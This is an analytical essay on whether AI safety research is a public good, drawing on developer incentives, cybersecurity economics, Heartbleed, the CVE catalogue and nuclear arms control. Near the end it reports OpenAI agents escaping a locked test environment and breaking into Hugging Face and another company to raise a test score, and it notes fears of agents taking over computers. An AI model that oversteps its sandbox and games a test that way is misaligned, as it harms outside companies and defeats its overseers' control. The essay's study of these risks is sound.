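Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three areas, including safety by design and the safety of interacting systems. Safety by design means building AI on different principles, for example so that mathematical proofs can guarantee its behaviour. With interacting systems, it may be impossible to say who is at fault. If several companies' trading programs cause a market crash together, for example, no company has much reason to prevent it.

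The remaining area, model organisms, fits the commercial case least well. Researchers deliberately build a fairly simple AI system with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, and test whether safety methods remove it. From a purely commercial point of view, a company could be better off not doing this research, which may alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. It may also make the company easier to sue, since a court is more likely to find a company negligent if it knew how its product could go wrong.

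Companies may also do popular kinds of research badly. A developer wants evaluations that show its systems are safe, which gives it a reason to write tests that are easy to pass. It could pay outsiders to write them, but Delaney and colleagues point out that outsiders may be too lenient with their clients, as some accountants have been. A count of papers on evaluations doesn't measure how demanding the tests are.

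Their count ended in July 2024, so it is now out of date, and they acknowledged gaps in it at the time. For example, DeepMind was already working on how AI systems interact, but its papers didn't meet the search criteria. They also thought that Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered model organisms, might keep studying them regardless of the incentives.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to help classify 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities, covering work up to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in the use of AI, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial uses, hallucinations and copyright.

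Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company may not want to publicise problems with a product it is selling. That is plausibly part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because the figure for the universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6%. Strauss and colleagues also stress that outside researchers can't get data on how people use deployed systems. The low figure is also hard to interpret for hallucinations, because companies have strong reasons to reduce them and may be doing a great deal of that work without publishing the results.

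*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives more recent figures for the whole field, without separating companies from universities. The combined share of safety papers on robustness, defence, threat modelling and limits on what models can do grew from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025, as chat models came into wide use. Over the same period, agent foundations, a theoretical field that Delaney and colleagues counted as part of safety by design, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The shares are unstable for years with few papers, and a field's share can fall while its number of papers stays steady. Still, the shares moved in the direction that Delaney and colleagues' analysis would suggest. Commerce is not the only explanation, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of the main proponents of agent foundations, moved away from it after losing confidence that it would produce results in time.

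### What the companies keep to themselves

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, long known for publishing its science, was holding back research to give Google an advantage. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said the company withheld work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

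DeepMind said that it still shares a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The change began in 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, another Google AI group. Teams working on commercial products now get more resources than those doing research. One former scientist complained that the company had come to care "less about research for the public good".

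These reports are about AI research in general, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. An embargoed paper is a club good for six months and a public good afterwards, which is a tolerable compromise if the research would not be worth paying for without the delay. Withholding information about a model's weaknesses is worse, because the people who use the model need that information most and don't get it.

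### Who is harmed, and who can pay

Developers have the strongest commercial reason to pay for safety when the people harmed are customers who can see the harm and leave. That reason is weaker when customers like the thing that harms them. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits against Character.ai, a company whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The plaintiffs call the chatbots addictive by design, a quality that can make a product both commercially successful and dangerous.

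In cases of misuse, the customer wants the harm and will regard a refusal as a defect. The intended victim would want the system to refuse, but may not be a customer. Reputation and the law still give the developer reasons to prevent misuse, but usefulness, the most dependable of the three motives, now favours the less safe product.

Harm to outsiders can also be larger than anything the developer could lose. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but even if the courts took everything the developer had, its expected loss would be only $100 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $300 million a year would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the developer's shareholders. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it lacks the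 assets to compensate its victims in full.

Trout asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, a figure chosen because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Many smaller companies probably could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it by raising more money from investors. These judgements may not hold for long, because they depend on the companies' finances in 2025, when Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion and growing fast. A catastrophe could also cost far more than $20 billion.

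Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours compulsory insurance as a remedy, was surprised to conclude that AI companies' inability to pay for an accident is not the main problem. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because the race for market share matters more to them. A startup that loses money every year depends on investors who expect rapid growth. It is more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than because of a catastrophe, so it makes sense for the company to worry about its rivals first.

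Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks includes reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% also said that safety research should have a higher priority. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, since researchers may want more attention for any problem they take seriously, and they don't have to say what should get less. The rushed tests are more persuasive because companies were saving time on work meant to detect catastrophic risks.

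A disaster would also hurt developers that had nothing to do with it. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island and expects a similar AI accident to damage the whole industry's reputation. Each developer therefore benefits when the others are careful, but they give it nothing in return for its own care. This gives companies a selfish reason to share some safety methods, even with rivals, though a weaker one than if they bore the whole loss.

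The commercial case is weakest for basic research into preventing catastrophes. Improvements to RLHF are small, quick and often profitable. But if more capable systems turn out to need a new approach, such as one with mathematical guarantees, someone must fund years of work that may fail and that others can copy if it succeeds. Trout strongly suspects that companies supply too little of this research. A public funder would probably achieve more by supporting it, or by funding model organisms that a company's lawyers might not want the company to have, than by helping to make chatbots more accurate.

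## How cybersecurity research and defence are paid for

Companies have paid for their own computer security for decades, while also relying on research and software that nobody charges for. Both sides of the argument about AI safety can therefore find support in cybersecurity. The field contains at least three kinds of good, so The National Interest's *Cybersecurity* (2018) is too broad in comparing all of it to clean air and national defence.

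| Kind of good | Examples in security | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A firm's security staff, firewalls and backups | The firm |
| Club | Subscriptions to threat intelligence (news of current attacks and how they work) | Subscribers |
| Public | Published software flaws, open encryption standards, free code that many products share | Governments, donors, volunteers and some companies |

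As with AI safety methods, publishing security research turns it from a club good into a public good. A security company that finds a flaw in a web browser can at first protect only its own customers. Publishing the flaw lets everyone guard against it, but attackers can read about it too.

### What a firm should spend on itself

The best-known model of the private part comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm that wants to protect one set of information, such as its customer list, and they use four quantities:

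- **L** is the firm's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks.
- **v** is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection.
- **z** is the amount the firm spends on extra protection.
- **S(z, v)** is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z.

Without extra protection, the firm's expected loss is vL. The net benefit of spending z is

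[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

and the firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

One form Gordon and Loeb use for S is v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how well the spending works. Suppose the expected loss is $1 million a year, β is 1, and $250,000 of protection would halve the loss. That protection is worth buying because it saves $500,000. Another $250,000 would cut the remaining loss from $500,000 to about $333,000, which saves less than it costs. The best amount is $250,000, or 25% of the expected loss, and no value of α gives a higher share when β is 1. When β is 2, the highest possible share is about 30%, and as β grows it approaches 1/e, or about 37%. They found the same ceiling for a second broad class of functions, and they say the best share is usually well below it.

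The ceiling depends on the assumptions that even a very small amount of spending helps and that each further dollar helps less than the one before. The model also assumes that the firm faces a single threat, can't deter attackers, and cares only about the average result. Later work showed that relaxing one of the mathematical conditions can raise the best share to as much as 100%.

For the question of public goods, the more important limitation is that L includes only the firm's own loss. Suppose that in the example above, the firm's customers would lose a further $3 million a year on average. The firm would still spend $250,000, leaving a combined expected loss of $2 million. The best amount for the firm and its customers together is $750,000, which would cut the combined expected loss to $1 million. That amount is 19% of the original combined loss of $4 million and 75% of the firm's own.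 The 37% limit on what a firm ought to spend therefore assumes that nobody else is harmed. Gordon and Loeb also say that their model is not meant for public assets or catastrophic losses, so it sets no limit on spending to prevent an AI disaster.

Moore writes in *Introducing the Economics of Cybersecurity* that systems often fail because the organisations that defend them don't bear the full cost of a failure. For example, companies that run critical infrastructure connected their control systems to the internet because it brought measurable savings. Customers also can't easily see how much a company spends on security, so spending more may not win it any business.

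### When one party's security depends on another's

The Conficker worm, which had infected between 9 and 15 million computers at its peak in early 2009, is a good example of harm to outsiders. Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams explain in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security* that the worm did little damage to the computers it infected, but used them, mostly when they were idle, to send spam and attack other systems. Many of the machines were in call centres and other large offices, where removing the worm cost more than putting up with it. Years later, 1.7 million machines were still infected.

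The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out who does the work in situations like this. Each party i chooses an amount of effort xᵢ, which costs it cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. Its expected gain is

P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where P is the probability that the system works and F combines everyone's efforts in one of three ways, which match Barrett's aggregate-effort, weakest-link and best-shot goods:

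- **Total effort:** F is the sum, as when several people check the same code for mistakes.
- **Weakest link:** F is the minimum, as when an intruder needs only one way in.
- **Best shot:** F is the maximum, as when several teams look for a repair and one success is enough for all.

Varian assumes only that more effort makes the system more likely to work, with diminishing returns. For example, if the probability that the system works is P(F) = F/(1 + F), where F is effort, one unit of effort gives a 50% chance and nine units give 90%. Consider a bank that relies on free code maintained by a volunteer. The bank values working code at 192, and effort costs it 3 per unit because its staff don't know the code well. The volunteer values working code at only 4, but effort costs the volunteer only 1 per unit.

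With this P, a party on its own would stop at √(v/c) − 1 units of effort, which is 7 for the bank and 1 for the volunteer. The table compares the result when each party looks after its own interests with the best result for the two together.

| | Acting separately | Chance that the system works | Best for both together | Chance that the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Bank 7, volunteer 0 | 87.5% | Bank 0, volunteer 13 | 93% |
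| Weakest link | 1 each | 50% | 6 each | 86% |
| Best shot | Bank 7, volunteer 0 | 87.5% | Bank 0, volunteer 13 | 93% |

In the total-effort case, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work. The bank's ratio is 64 and the volunteer's is 4, so the bank does 7 units and the volunteer, who would do only 1 unit alone, has no reason to add any. This is inefficient, because the bank's 7 units cost 21, while the volunteer could do 13 units for 13. If the bank paid the volunteer 13 to do them, its own net gain would rise from 147 to about 165, and the volunteer would be slightly better off too. The result is the same in the best-shot case, because only one party does any work.

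In the weakest-link case, neither party gains by doing more than the other. The volunteer stops at 1 unit, so the bank does too, however much it has at stake. Even this is the best of several stable outcomes. In a worse one, each expects the other to do nothing, so neither starts. Raising both to 6 units would increase their combined gain from 94 to 144, but the volunteer would be worse off unless the bank compensated them.

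Varian also considers what happens as more people join. If security depends on total effort, a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply. If it depends on the weakest link, a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is expensive, so the system becomes less reliable. But when everyone has the same costs and values, nobody can free-ride on weakest-link security, because anyone who does less also lowers their own security. The group can then settle on the right amount of effort, whereas it would do too little if security depended on total effort.

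A party that can commit first may also avoid the work. If the volunteer were replaced by a second bank that values the code at 147 and pays 3 per unit, that bank would do 6 units on its own. If the first bank announces that it will do nothing and the second believes it, the second does those 6 units. The first bank's gain rises from 147 to about 165, while the chance that the code works falls from 87.5% to 86%.

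One remedy is to fine the party that can most easily prevent failure an amount equal to everyone else's loss. In the original example, with total effort, the volunteer would owe 192 whenever the code failed, and so would choose to do 13 units of work. But a real volunteer facing that fine would probably stop maintaining the code, so paying for the work makes more sense here. For weakest-link security, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it fell below a set standard of care (6 units in the example). If the volunteer had to compensate the bank for every failure, the bank would have no reason to do its own share.

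### Do markets supply too little security?

Varian assumes that all parties know they depend on one another, and his calculations don't measure how often real firms fail to act on that dependence. Economists who have studied the security market disagree about how large the problem is.

Kobayashi (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs of the Provision of Cybersecurity*, argues on theoretical grounds that uncoordinated spending can produce too much private protection, such as locks and safes, and too little security information. The usual explanation for the excess is that a visible lock sends the burglar next door, so the neighbour buys one too, and the street may have as many burglaries as before. Firms produce too little security information because they can free-ride on one another's discoveries. Kobayashi suggests that firms may need collective organisations to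 produce this information, and that these organisations should protect it from outsiders. That gives firms a reason to join and pay, but it also makes the information a club good.

Pym and colleagues think that firms buy too little private protection as well. In their model, attackers know how well protected firms are on average, but not which ones are weak. More of them join in until an attack is no longer worth its cost. Suppose there are 100 firms, each with a 50% chance of losing $10,000 to its attackers, who share the money equally. If an attack costs $100, each firm will attract about 50 attacks. If one firm then improves its defences and halves its own chance of loss, the average chance falls to 49.75%, and attacks per firm fall to 49.75. There are 25 fewer attacks in total, but the firm that paid avoids only a quarter of one, and it has little reason to take the other firms' benefit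 into account.

Kobayashi's burglars and these attackers differ in what they can see. Attackers who can recognise a well-defended target attack its neighbours instead, but if they can't tell which targets are well defended, good defences make attacking less profitable in general. Both happen in practice. Someone who scans the internet for unprotected machines is choosing among targets, while someone who sends a fraudulent email to millions of people mostly isn't. So we can't tell from the theory alone whether firms spend too much or too little on protecting themselves. The argument that too little information is shared is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what attackers can see.

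#### The sceptics' evidence

Powell (2005), in *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, found that American financial firms were devoting a great deal of money, staff and planning to security, and that the amounts were growing. He argued that this would not happen if cybersecurity were purely a public good, and he saw no general tendency for firms to wait for others to innovate. He also thought regulators could easily end up requiring firms to spend more on security than the breaches this prevented would have cost.

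Banks are a favourable case for this argument, because a bank that is careless with security can lose its own money and its customers' trust. Their spending on security shows that protection is worth buying, but not that anyone is paying enough for the things banks share with others. In the example with the volunteer, someone looking only at the bank would see it spending 21 on security and might conclude that nobody was free-riding.

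Powell also replied to Tom Ridge, the former US homeland security chief, who had said that any insecure computer anywhere was a weak link that could start a chain reaction. Powell pointed out that if this were literally true, American policy could not solve the problem, because insecure computers would remain in other countries. This is a good objection to relying on one country's rules for a weakest-link good. It is a weaker objection to public funding for research, because a discovery made in one country can protect computers in every country.

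*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure* criticises some analysts for inferring a market failure from any externality. A firm's defences may benefit its neighbours even though further spending would not, and in that case a regulator has nothing to correct. The logic is sound, but whether it applies has to be checked case by case. With Conficker, a more thorough clean-up by large offices would have protected other people, but the offices didn't do it because they would have had to pay for it themselves.

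Economists of the market-process school take the argument further. They regard today's shortcoming as tomorrow's business opportunity, so they ask how quickly the market corrects its mistakes. They point out that attacks will always happen because perfect security is impossible, and that customers may reasonably prefer a faster or cheaper product to a safer one. Their evidence includes the following cases:

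- Payment card companies agreed on a common security standard in 2004, with fines or expulsion for firms that break it. The number of security incidents at financial businesses stayed roughly level between 2005 and 2019, while electronic payments grew rapidly.
- Software makers were often slow to repair flaws in the 1980s. Under pressure from customers, Microsoft made security a priority in 2002, and in 2003 it began releasing repairs on a fixed day each month, a practice that spread to other companies. Shahzad and colleagues (2012) calculated that the share of flaws with a repair ready before the public heard of them rose from 40% in 2005 to over 85% between 2008 and 2011.
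- Logins that require a phone as well as a password became common once most people had smartphones, although an earlier version with a physical card had failed because customers found it a nuisance.

These improvements are real, but they are selected successes. Two of the three are products or services that customers pay for, directly or indirectly, so one would expect a market to provide them well. Much of the pressure on companies to repair software came from researchers and users who published flaws for anyone to read, so a public good helped improve a private one. Many attacks still exploit flaws because the victim has not installed an existing repair, a weakest-link problem that better software alone doesn't solve.

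#### Taddeo's case for public management

In 2019, the philosopher Taddeo argued that governments should manage part of cybersecurity as a public good. Taddeo divides the field into robustness (building systems that keep working properly when something goes wrong), resilience (monitoring systems to detect threats) and response (acting against attackers), and would treat only robustness as a public good. Taddeo considers robustness a club good at present, because people who can't afford it go without it. For instance, makers of cheap internet-connected devices may leave it out to keep prices low.

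Under Taddeo's proposal, the public sector would set standards and share the cost of testing and certification, companies would design robust products, and users would take basic precautions. Users could still pay something, as long as everyone could afford adequate security. Taddeo expects that firms would also share more information about flaws.

Taddeo would not call monitoring a public good, because it can mean scanning people's emails or recording how they move a mouse, and the label might make surveillance harder to oppose. Taddeo also excludes responding to attacks, because companies that strike back at intruders could escalate a conflict. Some US senators proposed in 2018 to let companies do so, without success. Taddeo's reasons are moral and political, and have little to do with rivalry or excludability. The model is traffic lights, which society treats as a public good because they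 make roads safer. The argument can therefore justify public spending on security, but can't show that the market fails to supply it.

Taddeo cites figures showing that cyberattacks are common and increasing. In one survey, 90% of companies supporting critical infrastructure had suffered at least one damaging attack between 2017 and 2019. Attacks on internet-connected devices rose about 40%, from an average of 3,650 a month in 2016 to 5,200 in 2018. These figures don't show underinvestment, because that would also require evidence that more protection would have prevented enough damage to be worth its cost.

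*Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* has a similar limitation, because it assumes that private firms strongly tend to underinvest. But in its survey, firms invested more when they treated security as an important part of their internal controls for financial reporting. This suggests that a government could use accounting rules to influence firms' security investment fairly cheaply, without funding that investment itself.

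### What happened to three shared goods

The market for security that firms buy to protect themselves has grown enormously despite its faults, but the free code and public records these firms also depend on have had much less reliable support.

#### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free code that a large share of the world's websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the code for about two years. It let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys.

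Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote that month that OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Most of its income came from contract work for particular customers. Only one person worked on the code full-time, and Marquess thought the project needed at least six. Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports free software, set up a fund for neglected code such as OpenSSL. About a dozen large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. The fund soon agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

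As with the bank and the volunteer, money finally went to the people who could do the work most cheaply. But the standard account of free riding doesn't fully explain the long delay. Each of those companies probably had far more at stake than the salary of a few programmers, so by Barrett's condition, B₁ > C, one of them should have paid for the work alone. Perhaps each hoped that another would, but it seems at least as likely that most had never asked who maintained the code. A shared good can be underfunded because its users overlook it, even when a single user would gain by paying for all of it.

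Companies did examine OpenSSL for flaws, and a Google researcher and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed. Large users of shared code have some reason to look for its flaws, and everyone benefits when they report them. They have less reason to pay for routine maintenance, which might have prevented Heartbleed.

#### The CVE catalogue

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Without it, two security companies could describe the same flaw under different names, and a customer might not realise that one supplier's fix addressed the flaw in another's warning. The catalogue is free to use worldwide. The non-profit MITRE runs it under a contract with the US government, which has therefore been paying for a good that benefits every country.

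On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the catalogue of security flaws would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract at the last moment for eleven months, to March 2026. Some members of the catalogue's board announced a foundation meant to make the catalogue less dependent on a single government. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database of flaws in May 2025.

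The catalogue's near-lapse is evidence of a different weakness from OpenSSL's, because the industry knew the catalogue was important and it had a funder. When one government pays for a good alone, other countries have little reason to budget for it, and a single contract decision can put it at risk. A second catalogue offers some protection, but it could undo part of the benefit if the two number flaws differently, since common numbering is a coordination good in Barrett's sense.

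#### AI developers' programmes for defenders

In 2026, AI developers began giving selected defenders early access to models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's programme is called Project Glasswing and OpenAI's is called Daybreak. This access is a club good, and it is deliberately restricted because defenders benefit from a head start only while attackers don't have the same tool.

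Defenders can use their access to produce private or public goods. A bank that uses a model to repair its own payment system mainly protects itself and its customers. If the same model finds a flaw in code like OpenSSL and the maintainers publish a repair, everyone who installs the repair benefits. The programmes therefore do most for the public when they include the maintainers of free software. These maintainers may need paid time as well as access, because handling hundreds of flaws reported by a model is a great deal of work for a project with one full-time programmer.

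Developers have selfish reasons to run such programmes, since an attack carried out with one of their models would hurt their reputation. But they also choose who gets access and can end it at any time, so a country or software project that relies on such a programme is in much the same position as the users of a catalogue with a single funder.

### Which part of security to compare with AI safety research

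An AI company that tests its own model and monitors its customers is doing roughly what a bank does when it protects its network, and few people think taxpayers should pay for a bank's security staff. A published method for detecting whether a model conceals what it can do is closer to OpenSSL or the CVE catalogue, because any developer can use it. Open AI safety research should therefore be compared with these shared resources. The size of the security industry is weak evidence that companies will fund such research, since banks spent heavily on their own protection during the years when OpenSSL depended on contract work and small donations.

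Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so they should find it easier to agree on who pays for research into catastrophic AI risks than the users of OpenSSL did. OpenSSL had so many users that most could assume their own contribution would make no difference. After Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, became public, about a dozen companies agreed within weeks to share the cost, but by then a repair was already available. Research into catastrophic AI risks would need the money before anything had gone wrong.

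## Weapons control as the comparison, and the case for resilience instead

Safety research protects no one if a developer, or the government behind it, goes ahead without using the results. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons therefore think restraint is scarcer than knowledge. They want states and companies to agree not to build certain systems, or at least to delay them, and funding research can't produce that restraint.

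### Why two states may race when neither wants to

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to hold back on a risky line of AI development or race ahead with it. The numbers below are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 80 |
| A races | 80, 10 | 40, 40 |

As with Bob and Sally's radio station, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. By racing, A gets 80 instead of 60 if B holds back, and 40 instead of 10 if B races. So both race and get 40 each, when they could have had 60 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side does better by breaking it.

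This table leaves out the danger to the state that builds the system. Suppose racing carries a 10% chance of an accident in which the builder loses 250, an expected loss of 25.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 55 |
| A races | 55, 10 | 15, 15 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because 60 is more than 55. If B races, A still prefers to race, because 15 is more than 10. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are stable outcomes, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A treaty would need little enforcement, since neither side gains by racing while the other holds back, but each side would need a way to check that the other was holding back.

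A's best choice depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of an accident is below 8%, the expected loss is under 20 and A does better by racing, whatever B does. If it is above 12%, the expected loss is over 30 and A does better by holding back, even if B races. A government that believed the risk was 15% would therefore hold back, while one that believed it was 5% would race. If research established that the risk was high, it could produce restraint without a treaty.

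An accident might also lower the other state's payoff by 250. If both states raced, each would then get −10 instead of 15 (assuming the damage adds up if both have accidents). But neither would become more willing to hold back, because A can't make B's system safer by stopping its own work. The harm to the other state is an externality, and it makes an agreement more valuable but no easier to reach.

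Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a similar race between development teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. More teams and more hostility between them increased the danger. Surprisingly, better information about one another's capabilities also increased it, because teams that know the race is close take more risks. If that is right, inspectors should report whether a state is following the rules but reveal as little as possible about its progress.

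### What nuclear control relies on

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of treaties and partly because nuclear weapons are easier to control than most technologies.

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and take large industrial plants to produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, and its supply is in some ways even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

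But chips become less of a bottleneck over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,250 in two years and about 160 in four. Companies can also rent chips in another country's data centre. A limit on chips can therefore delay a rival at the frontier, but it can't permanently keep a particular capability out of reach.

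AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors weigh material, seal containers and install cameras. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until 1991, after which the agency sought stronger powers. A large data centre is easy to find because it uses a lot of electricity, but an inspector outside can't tell whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. Finding out would mean examining records that contain commercial and perhaps military secrets.

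Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, which looks more favourable for control. However, a finished model is a file, so anyone who steals it can copy it, and a developer that publishes it can't take it back. The companies also answer to investors, not just governments.

The norm against using nuclear weapons is the weakest parallel to AI. No country has used one in war since 1945, and a country gives up little of everyday value by not using them, whereas AI is valuable because people use it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. A general taboo on AI is out of the question, but a narrower one, such as a taboo on letting an AI system build its successor without human involvement, is at least conceivable.

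### The locks on nuclear weapons

One country also passed a nuclear safety technology, the permissive action link, to others. It is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. American laboratories developed it around 1960, when the US kept many of its weapons on allied bases in Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist who toured the bases with members of Congress, recalled seeing allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and a single American soldier on guard. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

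The US also stood to gain if the Soviet Union had such locks, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. American officials shared the idea, including in a public speech by the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, in December 1962. The US later helped France with the technology but refused to help China in the 1990s.

In 2007, David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that the US had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, but had not given it the locks that prevent unauthorized use. American lawyers worried that sharing them would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs.

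The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared several of these cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). An official can explain the general idea of a lock in a speech, but more advanced devices are part of the weapon's design, so explaining them reveals secrets and requires trust between the two countries' laboratories. Some AI safety methods would presumably be as easy to share as the general idea of a lock, while others would reveal how a developer trains its models.

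The locks are a good precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival, but they don't stop a government from ordering a launch. By preventing unauthorised launches, they might even make a government more comfortable with keeping weapons ready to fire. A country can also have a safety device without using it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that for years the US Air Force set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros, though the Air Force disputed this.

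### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of restraint that doesn't depend on a treaty. They argued that a state close to a decisive lead in AI would frighten its rivals into sabotaging its project. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then move to cyberattacks on power supplies and finally missile strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to seek dominance. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

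They combined this with two other policies. Governments would keep advanced chips and the most dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile states, much as they guard uranium. They would also strengthen their own economies and armed forces, partly by making more chips at home.

The first payoff table gives a rough idea of how likely sabotage would have to be to deter a state from racing alone. If a successful project is worth 80 to that state and a sabotaged one is worth 30, racing is no longer worthwhile once the chance of sabotage exceeds 40%. The rival would have to notice the project in time, be willing to attack it and do enough damage, and the racing state would have to believe all this beforehand.

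Critics doubted that these conditions would hold. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to tell when a rival was close, and that sabotage might only delay the rival. The same year, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that the threat differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack everyone can see, whereas a state threatening sabotage would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against a country that may have nuclear weapons.

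Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfectly clear limits. That is true, and data centres are large and hard to defend. But strikes of this kind have a mixed record. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly started a larger programme. The threat of sabotage also encourages hiding and dispersing computing power, which would make any later inspection agreement harder.

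### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, some of the people building the most capable systems began asking for restraint. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter later had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026).

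Employees of frontier US AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They were concerned with AI systems that do AI research. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explained that they wanted the ability to slow down if necessary. This is a much smaller request than a slowdown. OpenAI supported the aim.

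That request makes sense in an assurance game, where states and companies would hold back if others did, but won't until they can check on one another. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommended that the US and China use their talks to draw up joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Verification tools require research, so anyone who thinks restraint is the scarce good still has a reason to fund some research.

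#### Amodei's proposals

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress now, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over computers across the internet. He wanted three things:

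- Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements may be illegal.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

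Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believed that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, restraint is useful mainly because it gives researchers time to catch up, so restraint and research are complementary goods.

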